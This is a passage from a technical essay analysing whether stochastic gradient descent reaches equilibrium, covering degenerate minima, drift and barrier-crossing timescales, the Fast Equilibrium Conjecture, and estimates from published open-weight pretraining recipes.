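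The Gibbs derivation also required the flow of probability to be zero at every point. Stationarity requires only that as much probability flows into each region as out of it. Training can therefore be in a steady state while probability keeps circulating, just as tea keeps circulating at a steady level while someone stirs it. In the quadratic model of Mandt and colleagues, probability circulates around the minimum exactly when the matrices $C$ and $H$ don't commute. Roughly, this means that the directions in which the noise is strongest and weakest don't line up with those in which the loss is sharpest and flattest.

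Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Chaudhari and Soatto and by Kunin and colleagues on steady states with such currents. Similar circulation between basins would affect the calculation in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, in which the flow from valley 1 to valley 2 equals the flow back. That equality must hold at stationarity if there are only two valleys, but with three or more, probability can circulate among them, and comparing two valleys at a time then no longer gives the right odds.

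### Minima with directions of zero curvature

The free-energy formula also requires every curvature to be positive. If one eigenvalue of $H$ is zero, $\log\det H$ is minus infinity and the formula gives the basin infinite weight. Such a minimum is called degenerate, and neural networks have many of them, for instance wherever rescaling neighbouring layers leaves the loss unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that the quadratic approximation behind $\log\det H$ is inappropriate in deep learning for this reason.

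The volume of such a basin is usually finite once one restricts attention to a bounded region, and singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, supplies a way to measure it. Let $\epsilon$ be a small allowance of loss above the minimum. The volume of the region within that allowance shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum. For an ordinary quadratic minimum with $N$ parameters, $\lambda = N/2$. In one dimension, a minimum like $w^2$ has $\lambda = 1/2$ and one like $w^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$. At low temperature the free energy becomes approximately

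$$F \approx L + \lambda\,T\log\frac1T.$$

Among minima of equal loss, the Gibbs density favours degenerate ones more strongly as the temperature falls. A basin shaped like $w^4$ has about 10 times the probability of one shaped like $w^2$ when $T=10^{-4}$, and about 100 times when $T=10^{-8}$. If both minima are ordinary, as in the two-basin example, the odds at equal loss don't depend on temperature.

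These results describe the Gibbs density or, with $T=1/n$, the Bayesian posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which is favourable to singular learning theory, notes that most of the theory's results are about Bayesian inference and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. A run's behaviour at a degenerate minimum depends on the type of noise.

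Larsson analysed noise that is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. In his simplest example, the loss is a product of powers of two parameters, such as $w_1^4 w_2^2$, which is zero along both axes. A run on the $w_1$-axis jitters sideways in a valley whose width is proportional to $1/w_1^2$. Because the valley widens towards the origin, the run drifts that way on average, and the drift grows without limit as the run gets closer. Once the run reaches the $w_2$-axis, where the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance from the axis, it never leaves that axis. Larsson argues that, in general, runs move to more and more degenerate parts of the zero-loss set until they reach the most degenerate part connected to their starting point. He derives the candidate motion on each part but doesn't prove that the full process converges to it.

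Batch noise, unlike constant noise, is linked to curvature. Corlouer and Macé show in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* that the link they found in toy landscapes also holds near critical points for any model that is linear in its input and smooth enough in its parameters. This link is why runs stuck to the valley floor in the landscape $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4$. By Larsson's reasoning, constant noise would have drawn them towards the origin, because the valley widens in that direction in proportion to $1/|w_2|$. Momentum also didn't help runs cross between the two flat minima of the one-dimensional example.

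Unpredictable data don't prevent this. The toy data in the post include random errors, like the label noise of the linear networks. Such errors move the parameters only along directions in which a small change affects the network's output, and a completely degenerate point has no such directions. With language data, gradient noise could therefore persist in most directions and still be absent, or very weak, in the directions that matter in singular learning theory. Corlouer and colleagues cite a more extreme case in deep linear networks, by Wang and Jacot. In that case, SGD's noise can't move a run from weight matrices of lower rank to weight matrices of higher rank, whereas noise of constant strength always has some chance of doing so. If runs can enter a region but never leave it, probability will accumulate there however small the region's volume.

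It is uncertain how much of this applies to large networks. Corlouer and Macé studied models with only one or two parameters, and they point out that language models usually stop training before convergence, typically near saddle points rather than minima. If the curvature in a direction is tiny but not zero, the noise along it will be weak and the parameters will move slowly rather than get stuck. AdamW also takes relatively large steps for parameters with small gradients, which could weaken the effect. Larsson's result, in turn, excludes noise proportional to the Hessian and requires a smoother loss than networks with common activation functions such as ReLU have.

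### A posterior adjusted for what SGD can reach

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (ICLR 2026) try to connect SGD to the Bayesian posterior without assuming ordinary minima. They treat training as diffusion through a porous material, where narrow passages slow a particle down. They start from the observation that after long training, weights often drift away from an earlier position more slowly than they would under Brownian motion. When they continued training small language models on the models' original data, a power law fit this drift well, with $r^2$ around 0.98.

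Their theory replaces the temperature with an effective diffusion coefficient $D$. It depends on the local learning coefficient, on how fast SGD explores new states, and on a length scale $\xi$ over which one averages the details of the landscape. In a region where $D$ is about constant, and with one friction constant set to 1, the steady state is

$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}.$$

The likelihood of $m$ examples is $e^{-mL}$, so raising $p_s$ to the power $mD$ recovers it, and multiplying by a prior then gives the posterior. SGD's distribution is a "tempered" posterior in the sense that the ranking of parameter settings by likelihood is the same, but the distribution is more or less concentrated than the posterior, depending on how accessible the region is. This has been offered as an explanation for the resemblance between SGD and Bayesian sampling that Mingard and colleagues reported in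 2020.

The formula gives the distribution within a region, but because $D$ differs between regions, it doesn't directly give the odds between two regions, which the argument about goals depends on.

To test the link to the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network with SGD on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. They approximated the posterior by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an algorithm that adds artificial noise to the gradient. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often each method landed in each cluster. Without the correction, SGD favoured one cluster, but the corrected distribution almost matched the posterior (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where 0 means identical). Part of this match comes from fitting, because they chose the value of $\xi$ that made the theory best fit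 the distribution of SGD solutions. The tests on language models checked only how the weights drift and did not compare SGD with a posterior.

There may also be no steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise could in principle keep probability flowing indefinitely, and that their theory doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimizers like Adam. They leave for future work how long SGD takes to equilibrate and how it behaves in the long run if it never does.

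## How long each kind of equilibrium takes

The time SGD needs to equilibrate depends on what has to settle. Weights can settle across a steep valley in a few dozen steps, while moving between two basins can take longer than any training run. Five processes matter here, and their durations depend on the learning rate $\eta$, the curvature $h$ and the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$. With batch size and weight decay fixed, the durations scale as follows, up to constant factors.

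| Process | Steps needed | After a tenfold cut in learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settling across a valley | $1/(\eta h)$ in each direction | 10 times as long |
| Settling of weight norms and rotation speeds | $1/(\eta\lambda)$ | 10 times as long |
| Drifting along connected minima towards flatter ones | $1/\eta^2$ | 100 times as long |
| Crossing a barrier | grows as $e^{\text{barrier}/T}$ | the exponent is 10 times as large |
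| Forgetting the start in function space | $1/(\eta\lambda)$, by conjecture | 10 times as long |

### Settling within a valley

When plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ minimizes a one-parameter loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$ with curvature $h$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, averaged over the noise. After $t$ steps, about $e^{-\eta h t}$ of the starting distance from the minimum remains, so the time constant is $1/(\eta h)$. With $\eta=0.001$, that is about 10 steps for a direction of curvature 100, 1,000 steps for curvature 1, and a million steps for curvature 0.001. A network with a wide range of curvatures can therefore be in equilibrium along its steep directions while still far from it along its shallow ones. For an adaptive optimizer, $h$ is the curvature after the optimizer has rescaled the parameters.

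Weight decay adds a pull towards zero, which changes the factor per step to $1-\eta(h+\lambda)$. The time constant becomes $1/(\eta(h+\lambda))$, which is at most $1/(\eta\lambda)$ unless the curvature is negative. With $\lambda=0.1$, the direction that took a million steps now takes about 9,900. A parameter in a completely flat direction would otherwise follow a random walk, with its variance growing forever, but weight decay makes the variance level off at $\eta c/(2B\lambda)$, where $c$ is the variance of the noise from a single example and $B$ is the batch size.

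In this quadratic model, a few multiples of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ are enough to reach local equilibrium in every direction. However, the model describes a single valley, with no other basins that a run could end up in. It also fails where the loss curves downwards more strongly than weight decay pulls back, because the weights there move away instead of settling.

### Weight norms and rotation speeds

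The same time constant, $1/(\eta\lambda)$, appears in AdamW for a reason that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. At each step AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ and adds a normalized gradient step. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, point out that this makes the weights an exponential moving average of past updates:

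$$w_t = \left(1-\frac1\tau\right)w_{t-1} + \frac1\tau\,q_t, \qquad \tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $q_t$ is the normalized gradient step divided by $-\lambda$. An update made $s$ steps ago contributes in proportion to $e^{-s/\tau}$, and the direct contribution of the starting weights fades at the same rate. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, $\tau$ is 10,000 steps, so 37% of that contribution is left after 10,000 steps and 5% after 30,000. If the learning rate changes during training, the fraction left is about $e^{-\lambda\sum\eta_t}$, so it fades more slowly as the learning rate decays.

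A run can lose all of its starting weights in this sense and still depend on where it started, because each $q_t$ comes from the gradient at the current weights, which depend on earlier weights. If there are two basins, around $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and a run starts near 1, then after many time constants recent updates account for the entire value of $w$, but those updates kept $w$ near 1.

Wang and Aitchison also looked for the best $\tau$ by training a 124-million-parameter version of NanoGPT, a small language model, on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text dataset, for about four epochs each. The best weight decay fell as the dataset grew, while the best $\tau$, measured in epochs, stayed fairly stable. If developers tune weight decay this way and keep the number of epochs fixed, $\tau$ measured in steps grows in proportion to the length of the run, so training on more data doesn't make the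 run last for more time constants.

Many networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by a positive constant can then leave the output unchanged, and weights with this property are called scale-invariant. Because only their direction affects the output, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras, each gradient step therefore makes the vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The length settles where the two effects balance.

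Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked this out for several optimizers by treating the updates as pure noise. For a weight vector with $C$ entries under AdamW, they get

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|w_t\|^2+\eta^2C.$$

The squared length approaches $\eta C/(2\lambda)$ with a time constant of about $1/(2\eta\lambda)$. Once it has settled, the vector turns by an average angle of

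$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

at each step, where $\beta_1$ is the momentum setting. With the values above and $\beta_1=0.9$, the squared length settles in about 5,000 steps and the vector then turns by about 0.19 degrees per step. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium, and they report that the predictions held well in a variety of real networks, even though the updates there aren't pure noise. For plain SGD on scale-invariant weights, *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) has a proof that the squared length approaches its predicted value at a geometric rate.

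In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) exactly solved a noiseless normalized regression problem with a constant learning rate and weight decay. They found a balance point, but it is unstable, and small departures from it spiral outwards. At the balance point the weights turn by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ per step, which agrees with Kosson and colleagues' formula when there is no momentum, but the two analyses differ about whether a run stays there. One reason for the instability is that gradients vanish near a perfect fit while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and the shorter the weights, the further a given step turns them. In language-model pretraining, gradient noise persists because text is unpredictable, so this failure is probably less of a concern than in the noiseless model.

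In any case, rotational equilibrium fixes how fast the weights turn. It doesn't determine which directions they end up pointing in.

### Drifting towards flatter minima

Noise can also move a run a long way without pushing it over any barrier. Consider a valley with loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,h(y)\,x^2,$$

which is zero all along the line $x=0$ and narrower where $h(y)$ is larger. Noise moves a run along the valley floor by the same zigzag as in the two-parameter landscape of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. Off the floor, the gradient has a component along the valley of $\tfrac12h'(y)x^2$, which pushes the run towards wider places. If the noise covariance equals the Hessian, as for a well-calibrated model with log loss, $x^2$ averages about $\eta/(2B)$. The average movement along the valley in one step is therefore

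$$\Delta y \approx -\eta\cdot\tfrac12h'(y)\cdot\frac{\eta}{2B} = -\frac{\eta^2}{4B}\,h'(y).$$

One factor of $\eta$ comes from the step size and the other from the width of the jitter. With $B=1$, $h=1$, $h'=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, drifting one unit along the valley takes 40,000 steps, while settling across it takes about 100. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.001 raises these to 4 million and about 1,000 steps.

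*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) develops a general theory of this drift for small learning rates. The theory allows any noise covariance but assumes that the minima form a smooth connected set. Blanc and colleagues had earlier followed the drift for about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, over which the total movement becomes negligible as $\eta$ shrinks. The 2021 theory covers on the order of $\eta^{-2}$ steps, long enough for the weights to move a substantial distance.

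The kind of flatness the drift favours depends on the form of the noise. When the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the drift lowers the sum of the curvatures, $\operatorname{tr}H$, whereas the volume term in the free energy is $\log\det H$. If the noise in the example had constant strength instead, the average of $x^2$ would be $T/h(y)$, the push along the valley would be $\tfrac{T}{2}h'(y)/h(y)$, and the drift would lower $\log h$, which is $\log\det H$ for a single curvature $h$.

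This drift can change what a model learns. Li, Wang and Arora study a regression problem with $d$ possible inputs, of which only $\kappa$ matter, using a model whose coefficients are built from products of weights. With label noise, SGD finds a good solution from any starting point using on the order of $\kappa\ln d$ examples. Noiseless gradient descent needs at least order $d$ examples when initialized in the kernel regime, where the model behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. Noise therefore removes a large effect of initialization in this problem, and does so within a single connected set of minima. This supports the idea that noise decides what is learned better than any example with barriers does, though it requires the full $1/\eta^2$ steps.

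Developers usually train language models with relatives of Adam, for which *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) derives a similar theory. The drift again takes order $1/\eta^2$ steps, but it can lead to a different solution. When the noise is proportional to the Hessian, SGD lowers the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam lowers the sum of their square roots. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 4 and 4 along two parameters, and another has 9 and 0. SGD drifts toward the first, because the sums are 8 and 9, while Adam drifts toward the second, because the sums of square roots are 4 and 3. In sparse regression, this bias helped Adam recover the correct solution from less data than SGD needed, but in deep matrix factorization Adam did no better.

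The theory for Adam excludes weight decay and assumes that $1-\beta_2$, which controls how quickly Adam's estimate of the squared gradient changes, shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.001$, $1-\beta_2$ would then be a constant times $10^{-6}$, whereas its usual default is $10^{-3}$.

*Flatter, Faster* (Cowsik, Can and Glorioso, 2022) finds that momentum also changes these times. With momentum $\beta$ and label noise, the drift time is proportional to $(1-\beta)^2/\eta^2$, so setting $\beta=0.9$ makes the drift a hundred times faster than with no momentum. In the paper's version of SGD, though, that setting also multiplies the long-run effect of each gradient by ten, so a tenfold higher learning rate without momentum would give the same speedup. Raising $\beta$ very close to 1 eventually slows the process, because settling across the valley then takes about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps.

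All of this assumes that the loss is level along the valley floor. If the loss still slopes there with gradient $g$, training moves downhill by $\eta g$ per step, which in the example exceeds the noise-driven drift whenever $g$ is greater than $\eta h'/(4B)$. With $\eta=0.001$, $B=1{,}000$ and $h'=1$, that threshold is only $2.5\times10^{-7}$. A language model whose loss is still falling may well be on such a slope. Noise can still bend its path towards flatter regions, but the slope mostly determines where it goes.

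### Crossing barriers

If two basins are separated by higher loss, a run has to climb against the slope to get from one to the other, and it needs an unusual sequence of kicks to do so. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long this takes for particles in a heat bath. For a barrier of height $\Delta L$, the mean escape time in steps is roughly

$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{A}{\eta}\,e^{\Delta L/T},$$

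where $A$ depends on the curvatures at the minimum and at the lowest point of the barrier. With a barrier of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.001, the exponential factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers $T$ to 0.0001 and raises the factor to $e^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{43}$. A barrier of 0.001 costs a factor of only 2.7 before the cut and 22,000 after it. A high learning rate can therefore make some barriers almost irrelevant, and lowering it can make the same barriers practically impossible to cross.

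The formula doesn't cover escapes from minima that are too sharp for SGD to stay in at the current learning rate. A run leaves these minima without climbing a barrier.

In the two-basin example from the free-energy calculation, the equilibrium odds in favour of the flatter basin were about $8\times10^{22}$ to 1. Suppose half of all runs start in each basin, and let $t_c$ be the time constant for crossing. The fraction of runs in the flatter basin after $t$ steps is then

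$$p(t)\approx 1-\tfrac12e^{-t/t_c}.$$

The split is 51:49 after 2% of the crossing time constant, about 82:18 after one full time constant, and 99:1 after almost four. The enormous equilibrium odds make no difference early on. With odds of only 150 to 1, the split after 2% of the time constant would still be 51:49.

Suppose the learning rate falls tenfold at that point and the barrier was ten times the original temperature. Crossings practically stop, and the split stays at 51:49 for the rest of training. The proportions in which runs first entered the basins would then predict where a run ends much better than the basins' volumes would. Based on volume alone, a run would almost certainly end in the flatter basin, but 49% of runs end in the other.

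Predicting $t_c$ for a real network is very difficult, as a study of grokking illustrates. Grokking is when a network suddenly improves on new data long after its performance on the training data has levelled off. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that such networks are stuck behind a loss barrier until noise carries them over it. They tested this in a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters and two features to learn. From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When they started it with only one feature learned, it stayed that way for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

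They then measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate, as Kramers's formula predicts ($R^2=0.991$). But the slope implied a barrier of $0.15\pm0.05$, much higher than the barrier of about 0.003 they calculated along the lowest path out. At a temperature of 0.001, the lower barrier multiplies the escape time by 20, and the higher one multiplies it by about $10^{65}$.

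Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to curvature in the other directions. That explanation is doubtful because, in the formula they use, those curvatures belong to the factor $A$, which doesn't depend on temperature. The curvatures can therefore shift the line up or down but can't make it steeper. The formula also implies that escape is faster over a broad pass, which Ersoy and Wiesner say this network has.

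Another possible explanation is that the noise was weak in the escape direction. Ersoy and Wiesner set the temperature scale from the total variance of the gradient, so if the noise in that direction was much weaker than this suggests, the barrier would look much higher than it is. This is plausible in linear networks, because learning another feature raises the rank of the weight matrices, and Wang and Jacot found a setting in which SGD's noise can't raise the rank at all. Whatever the cause, measuring the loss along a path between two networks isn't enough to tell how long SGD would take to get from one to the other.

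There may also be no barrier to cross. Researchers have often found low-loss paths between separately trained networks. If networks that behave differently lie on one connected valley floor, the relevant process is the slow drift along that floor. But SGD wouldn't necessarily follow a path that researchers found by searching for it.

### Forgetting the start in function space

The strongest argument that real training gets close to equilibrium is about the function a network computes rather than its weights, which avoids the barrier problem. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A network's outputs might therefore stop depending on where training started while its weights are still far from equilibrium.

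Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, propose that this happens in networks with normalization layers and weight decay, and that it happens quickly. Their Fast Equilibrium Conjecture concerns two populations of networks with different starting distributions, trained at the same constant $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Write $F(W_t;x)$ for the output on input $x$ after $t$ steps. The conjecture is that after a time of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$,

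$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(P_{F(W_t;x)},\,P_{F(W'_t;x)}\right)\approx0$$

for every input in some domain. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. A stronger form adds that the populations still match if both then go through the same further training, such as a final decay of the learning rate. Li, Lyu and Arora exclude pathological starting points, such as networks whose units are all inactive.

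The conjectured time is much shorter than the time for barrier crossing. With $\eta\lambda=10^{-4}$, it is on the order of 10,000 steps, whereas the classical bound for mixing in parameter space grows exponentially in $1/\eta$.

Part of the reasoning is a proof about weight norms. In a scale-invariant network, the step size that matters is the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$. If the total noise is roughly constant, this rate settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ within order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, whatever the initial learning rate and weight norm. If the drift along connected minima then takes a number of steps proportional to one over the square of the effective learning rate, it also takes order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. This second argument is rough, and the conjecture itself rests on experiments.

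Li, Lyu and Arora's most detailed experiment used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained 500 independent runs on each of three schedules, which differed in learning rate or weight decay for the first 80 epochs and then had the same product $\eta\lambda$. From epoch 81, average training and test errors were almost identical across schedules, and they remained so after all the runs moved to a lower learning rate without weight decay at epoch 121. The estimated differences between the schedules' predictions on individual test images also kept shrinking as more runs were included, as expected if the true differences were near zero.

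Five runs of a larger network, PreResNet32, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, followed different random schedules for 500 epochs and then switched to the same settings. Their accuracy and weight norms converged, and after a final decay all five reached a best test accuracy of about 95%. The time to equilibrium was measured by letting another network settle, disturbing its effective learning rate without changing $\eta\lambda$, and counting the steps until it recovered. The recovery time was almost proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

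These results are good evidence that networks forget their earlier learning rates and weight decay, but weaker evidence that a network forgets its starting weights. If every schedule draws random starting weights from the same distribution, the populations of 500 runs could match even if each run's behaviour still depended on its starting weights. Matching accuracy doesn't show that networks forget their starting weights either, since networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The disturbance in the timing experiment changed the effective learning rate but didn't initially change the network's function, so the experiment mainly tested how fast that rate recovers.

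The weights themselves had reached neither global equilibrium nor complete local equilibrium. In PreResNet32, averaging the weights of two networks from the same run improved test accuracy by 2%, and this kept working well beyond the usual training time. Li, Lyu and Arora cite earlier work in which averaging networks from different starting points did not help, so each run seems to stay in a region that depends on its start. The distance between two points on the same run also kept growing with the time between them, whereas it would level off if the weights had settled around one minimum.

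*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) proposes a separate conjecture in function space for the same reason. In its experiments, normalization layers also sped up mixing.

Mathematicians have since proved versions of the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture under various assumptions. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points*, assume simple Gaussian noise and no directions of zero curvature at critical points. Under these assumptions, runs first descend into a basin, then spread out within it, and only much later tunnel to other basins. The equilibrium one can observe in practice is the temporary one before tunnelling. Wang and Wang acknowledge that their assumptions don't represent typical neural network training.

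Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, instead allow minima to form a connected set, which is more realistic for large networks. They prove that all runs starting near this set approach the same equilibrium in about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the set is connected and compact. It does not show that a run can move between two separate sets.

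*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) removed several of the earlier restrictions on the minima. Its main technical result is that, with probability close to 1, a run stays in the basin where it started for an exponentially long time. This makes the conjecture more credible as a claim about fast equilibrium within a basin, but less useful for the argument about goals, which depends on runs moving between basins.

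### What would have to carry over to language models

The conjecture supports premise 4 in language-model pretraining only if the norms settle in a similar way. This seems plausible, because rotational equilibrium under AdamW takes order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps and language models use normalization layers. But Li, Lyu and Arora made their image networks exactly scale-invariant by fixing the last layer and the normalization layers' adjustable parameters. Language models usually train these parts, and some of their other weights are not scale-invariant.

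Training would also have to spend several time constants at a roughly constant $\eta\lambda$. The strong form of the conjecture allows for a final decay of the learning rate, provided that training reaches equilibrium first. If the learning rate instead falls steadily throughout training, equilibrium is not guaranteed.

The network must also have stopped learning at its current settings, which is a harder condition to meet. The image classifiers were trained on the same images hundreds of times, and their errors levelled off soon after their norms did. If a language model's loss keeps falling long after its weight norms have settled, its outputs are still changing and it isn't in equilibrium in function space. Researchers could test for this equilibrium directly by starting from networks with deliberately different behaviour, holding the learning rate and weight decay constant for many multiples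 of $1/(\eta\lambda)$, and comparing the networks' outputs. Matching loss curves wouldn't be enough, because they wouldn't show that the networks' behaviour no longer depended on how they started.

The conjecture compares populations on one input at a time, so it would also have to cover combinations of outputs. Suppose that in one population, half the networks answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. In another population, each network answers each question at random. Both populations are split 50:50 on each question, but only the first has networks with a consistent disposition, which is the kind of property a goal would be.

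Finally, every region where training runs get stuck would need to contain the relevant behaviours in about the same proportions. Symmetry guarantees this for regions that differ only by a swap of hidden units, because they contain the same functions. But no such symmetry connects networks that pursue different goals.

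## How far published pretraining runs get towards each equilibrium

Most of the durations in the previous section depend on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps, so anyone who knows these settings can estimate how far a run got. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish these settings, but closed laboratories don't. The K2 Team complains in *K2-V2* (2025) that the data, infrastructure and training dynamics of frontier models have increasingly become "black boxes". The figures below are therefore all for open-weight models, and outsiders can't check whether they hold for closed ones.

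### One run, phase by phase

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion (45T) tokens of text and images in batches of 100.6 million tokens, or about 447,000 steps. The main weight matrices were trained with the Muon optimizer and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed at its peak until 28T tokens, fell along a cosine curve until 40T, and then stayed at a tenth of the peak.

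| Tokens | Steps | Learning rate | Time constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 28T | 278,000 | $2.6\times10^{-4}$ | 7.2 |
| 28T to 40T | 119,000 | falling to $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | 1.7 |
| 40T to 45T | 50,000 | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.13 |

The last column is the sum of $\eta\lambda$ over the steps of each phase, assuming that Muon applies weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, as AdamW does. At the peak learning rate, the time constant $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is about 38,500 steps, so the first phase lasts about 7 time constants and the whole run about 9. By the end, the direct contribution of the starting weights has shrunk to about 0.01% of its original size.

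By 28T tokens, the faster processes have had plenty of time. The squared lengths of the weight vectors settle twice as fast as the weights, so they have gone through about 14 of their time constants. In the quadratic model of a single valley, every direction has settled, even the completely flat ones. Seven time constants should also be enough for the forgetting that the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture predicts, unless its unknown constant factor is large. On timing alone, this run could reach local equilibrium and perhaps the equilibrium of the conjecture.

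The last phase is much too short for that. At the final learning rate, the time constant in a completely flat direction is about 385,000 steps, and only 50,000 remain, so a departure from the new equilibrium shrinks by 12%. Only directions with a curvature of about 0.7 or more, measured after the optimizer's rescaling, go through a full time constant in this phase.

Drift along connected minima is slower still, because each step covers a distance proportional to $\eta^2$. The sum of $\eta^2$ over the run is about 0.022, whereas the theory for small learning rates needs a sum of order 1. At the peak rate, $1/\eta^2$ is 14.8 million steps, 33 times the length of the run.

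That figure is only a scaling estimate. The theory leaves out a constant that depends on the noise and on how curvature changes along the valley, and a list of training settings isn't enough to work it out. Learning rates also aren't directly comparable across optimizers. DeepSeek rescales each Muon update to a root mean square of 0.18, whatever the size of the gradient, so a learning rate of $2.6\times10^{-4}$ moves a typical weight by about $4.7\times10^{-5}$ per step. With plain SGD, the size of the step would depend on the gradient as well as the learning rate.

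For weights whose length doesn't affect the output, the angle they turn through is a more natural measure of step size. At rotational equilibrium without momentum, the squared angle is about $2\eta\lambda$ per step, which adds up to about 18 over this run. Li, Lyu and Arora give this as a rough argument that drift might take only order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Depending on the units, the run has either barely begun to drift or had time to finish, and we can't tell which from the settings.

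We can learn even less about barriers from published training recipes, because they include neither the barriers' heights nor the strength of the noise in the directions that lead over them.

### Other recipes

The number of time constants in a run is partly a choice. For K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, the K2 Team used Wang and Aitchison's time constant, expressed as a fraction of the run:

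$$\tau_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda S},$$

where $S$ is the number of steps and $\eta$ the peak learning rate. They looked for the best value in small models and scaled it to the length of the large run. This gave a target of about 0.107, and they set the weight decay to 0.05 to reach it. Nominally the run therefore lasts 9.4 time constants. But the learning rate fell along a cosine curve for almost the whole run, so its average was about half the peak and the true number is closer to 4.7.

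Four of the six models in the team's later report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), follow a similar rule. For these, $\tau_{\text{run}}$ is about 2.6 to 2.9 divided by the square root of the number of training tokens per active parameter. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for any one token.) Quadrupling the tokens for the same model would therefore only double the number of time constants. The developers use this rule because it gives a low loss, without considering whether the network forgets its starting point.

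*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was trained on 33T tokens with a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1. The batch started smaller, so there were at least 350,000 steps. That would be 7 time constants if the learning rate had stayed at its peak throughout. This figure is rough because the smaller early batches raise it and the learning-rate decay near the end lowers it.

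| Model | Steps | Peak learning rate | Steps per time constant at peak | Time constants in the run | Sum of $\eta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 447,000 | $2.6\times10^{-4}$ | 38,500 | 9.0 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at least 350,000 | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 50,000 | roughly 7 | roughly 0.01 |
| K2-V2 | 1,250,000 | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | 133,000 | 4.7 | 0.011 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 600,000 | $8\times10^{-4}$ | 12,500 | 26 | 0.16 |
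| K2-Horizon 3.7B and 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | $4\times10^{-4}$ | 41,700 | 26 | 0.18 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 1,100,000 | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 55,600 | 20 | 0.10 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 1,100,000 | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | 111,000 | 9.9 | 0.025 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 450,000 | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | 97,800 | 4.6 | 0.009 |

The amount of data is a poor guide to the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on almost four times as many tokens as K2-V2 but took about a third as many steps, because its batches were ten times larger.

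Within K2-Horizon, the largest model trains for the fewest time constants and the smallest models train for the most. The 36B-A4B model has about as many active parameters as a small dense model and trains for a similar number of time constants. Researchers mostly study noise and initialization in small networks, which they can afford to train many times. If those runs also last many more time constants than a flagship run, the studies may overstate how much training at full scale erases the effect of initialization.

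### Decay as freezing

Lowering the learning rate changes the distribution the run is heading for and slows every process that could bring the run to it. Similarly, as a liquid cools into glass, its molecules rearrange more and more slowly until they are stuck in an arrangement left over from a higher temperature.

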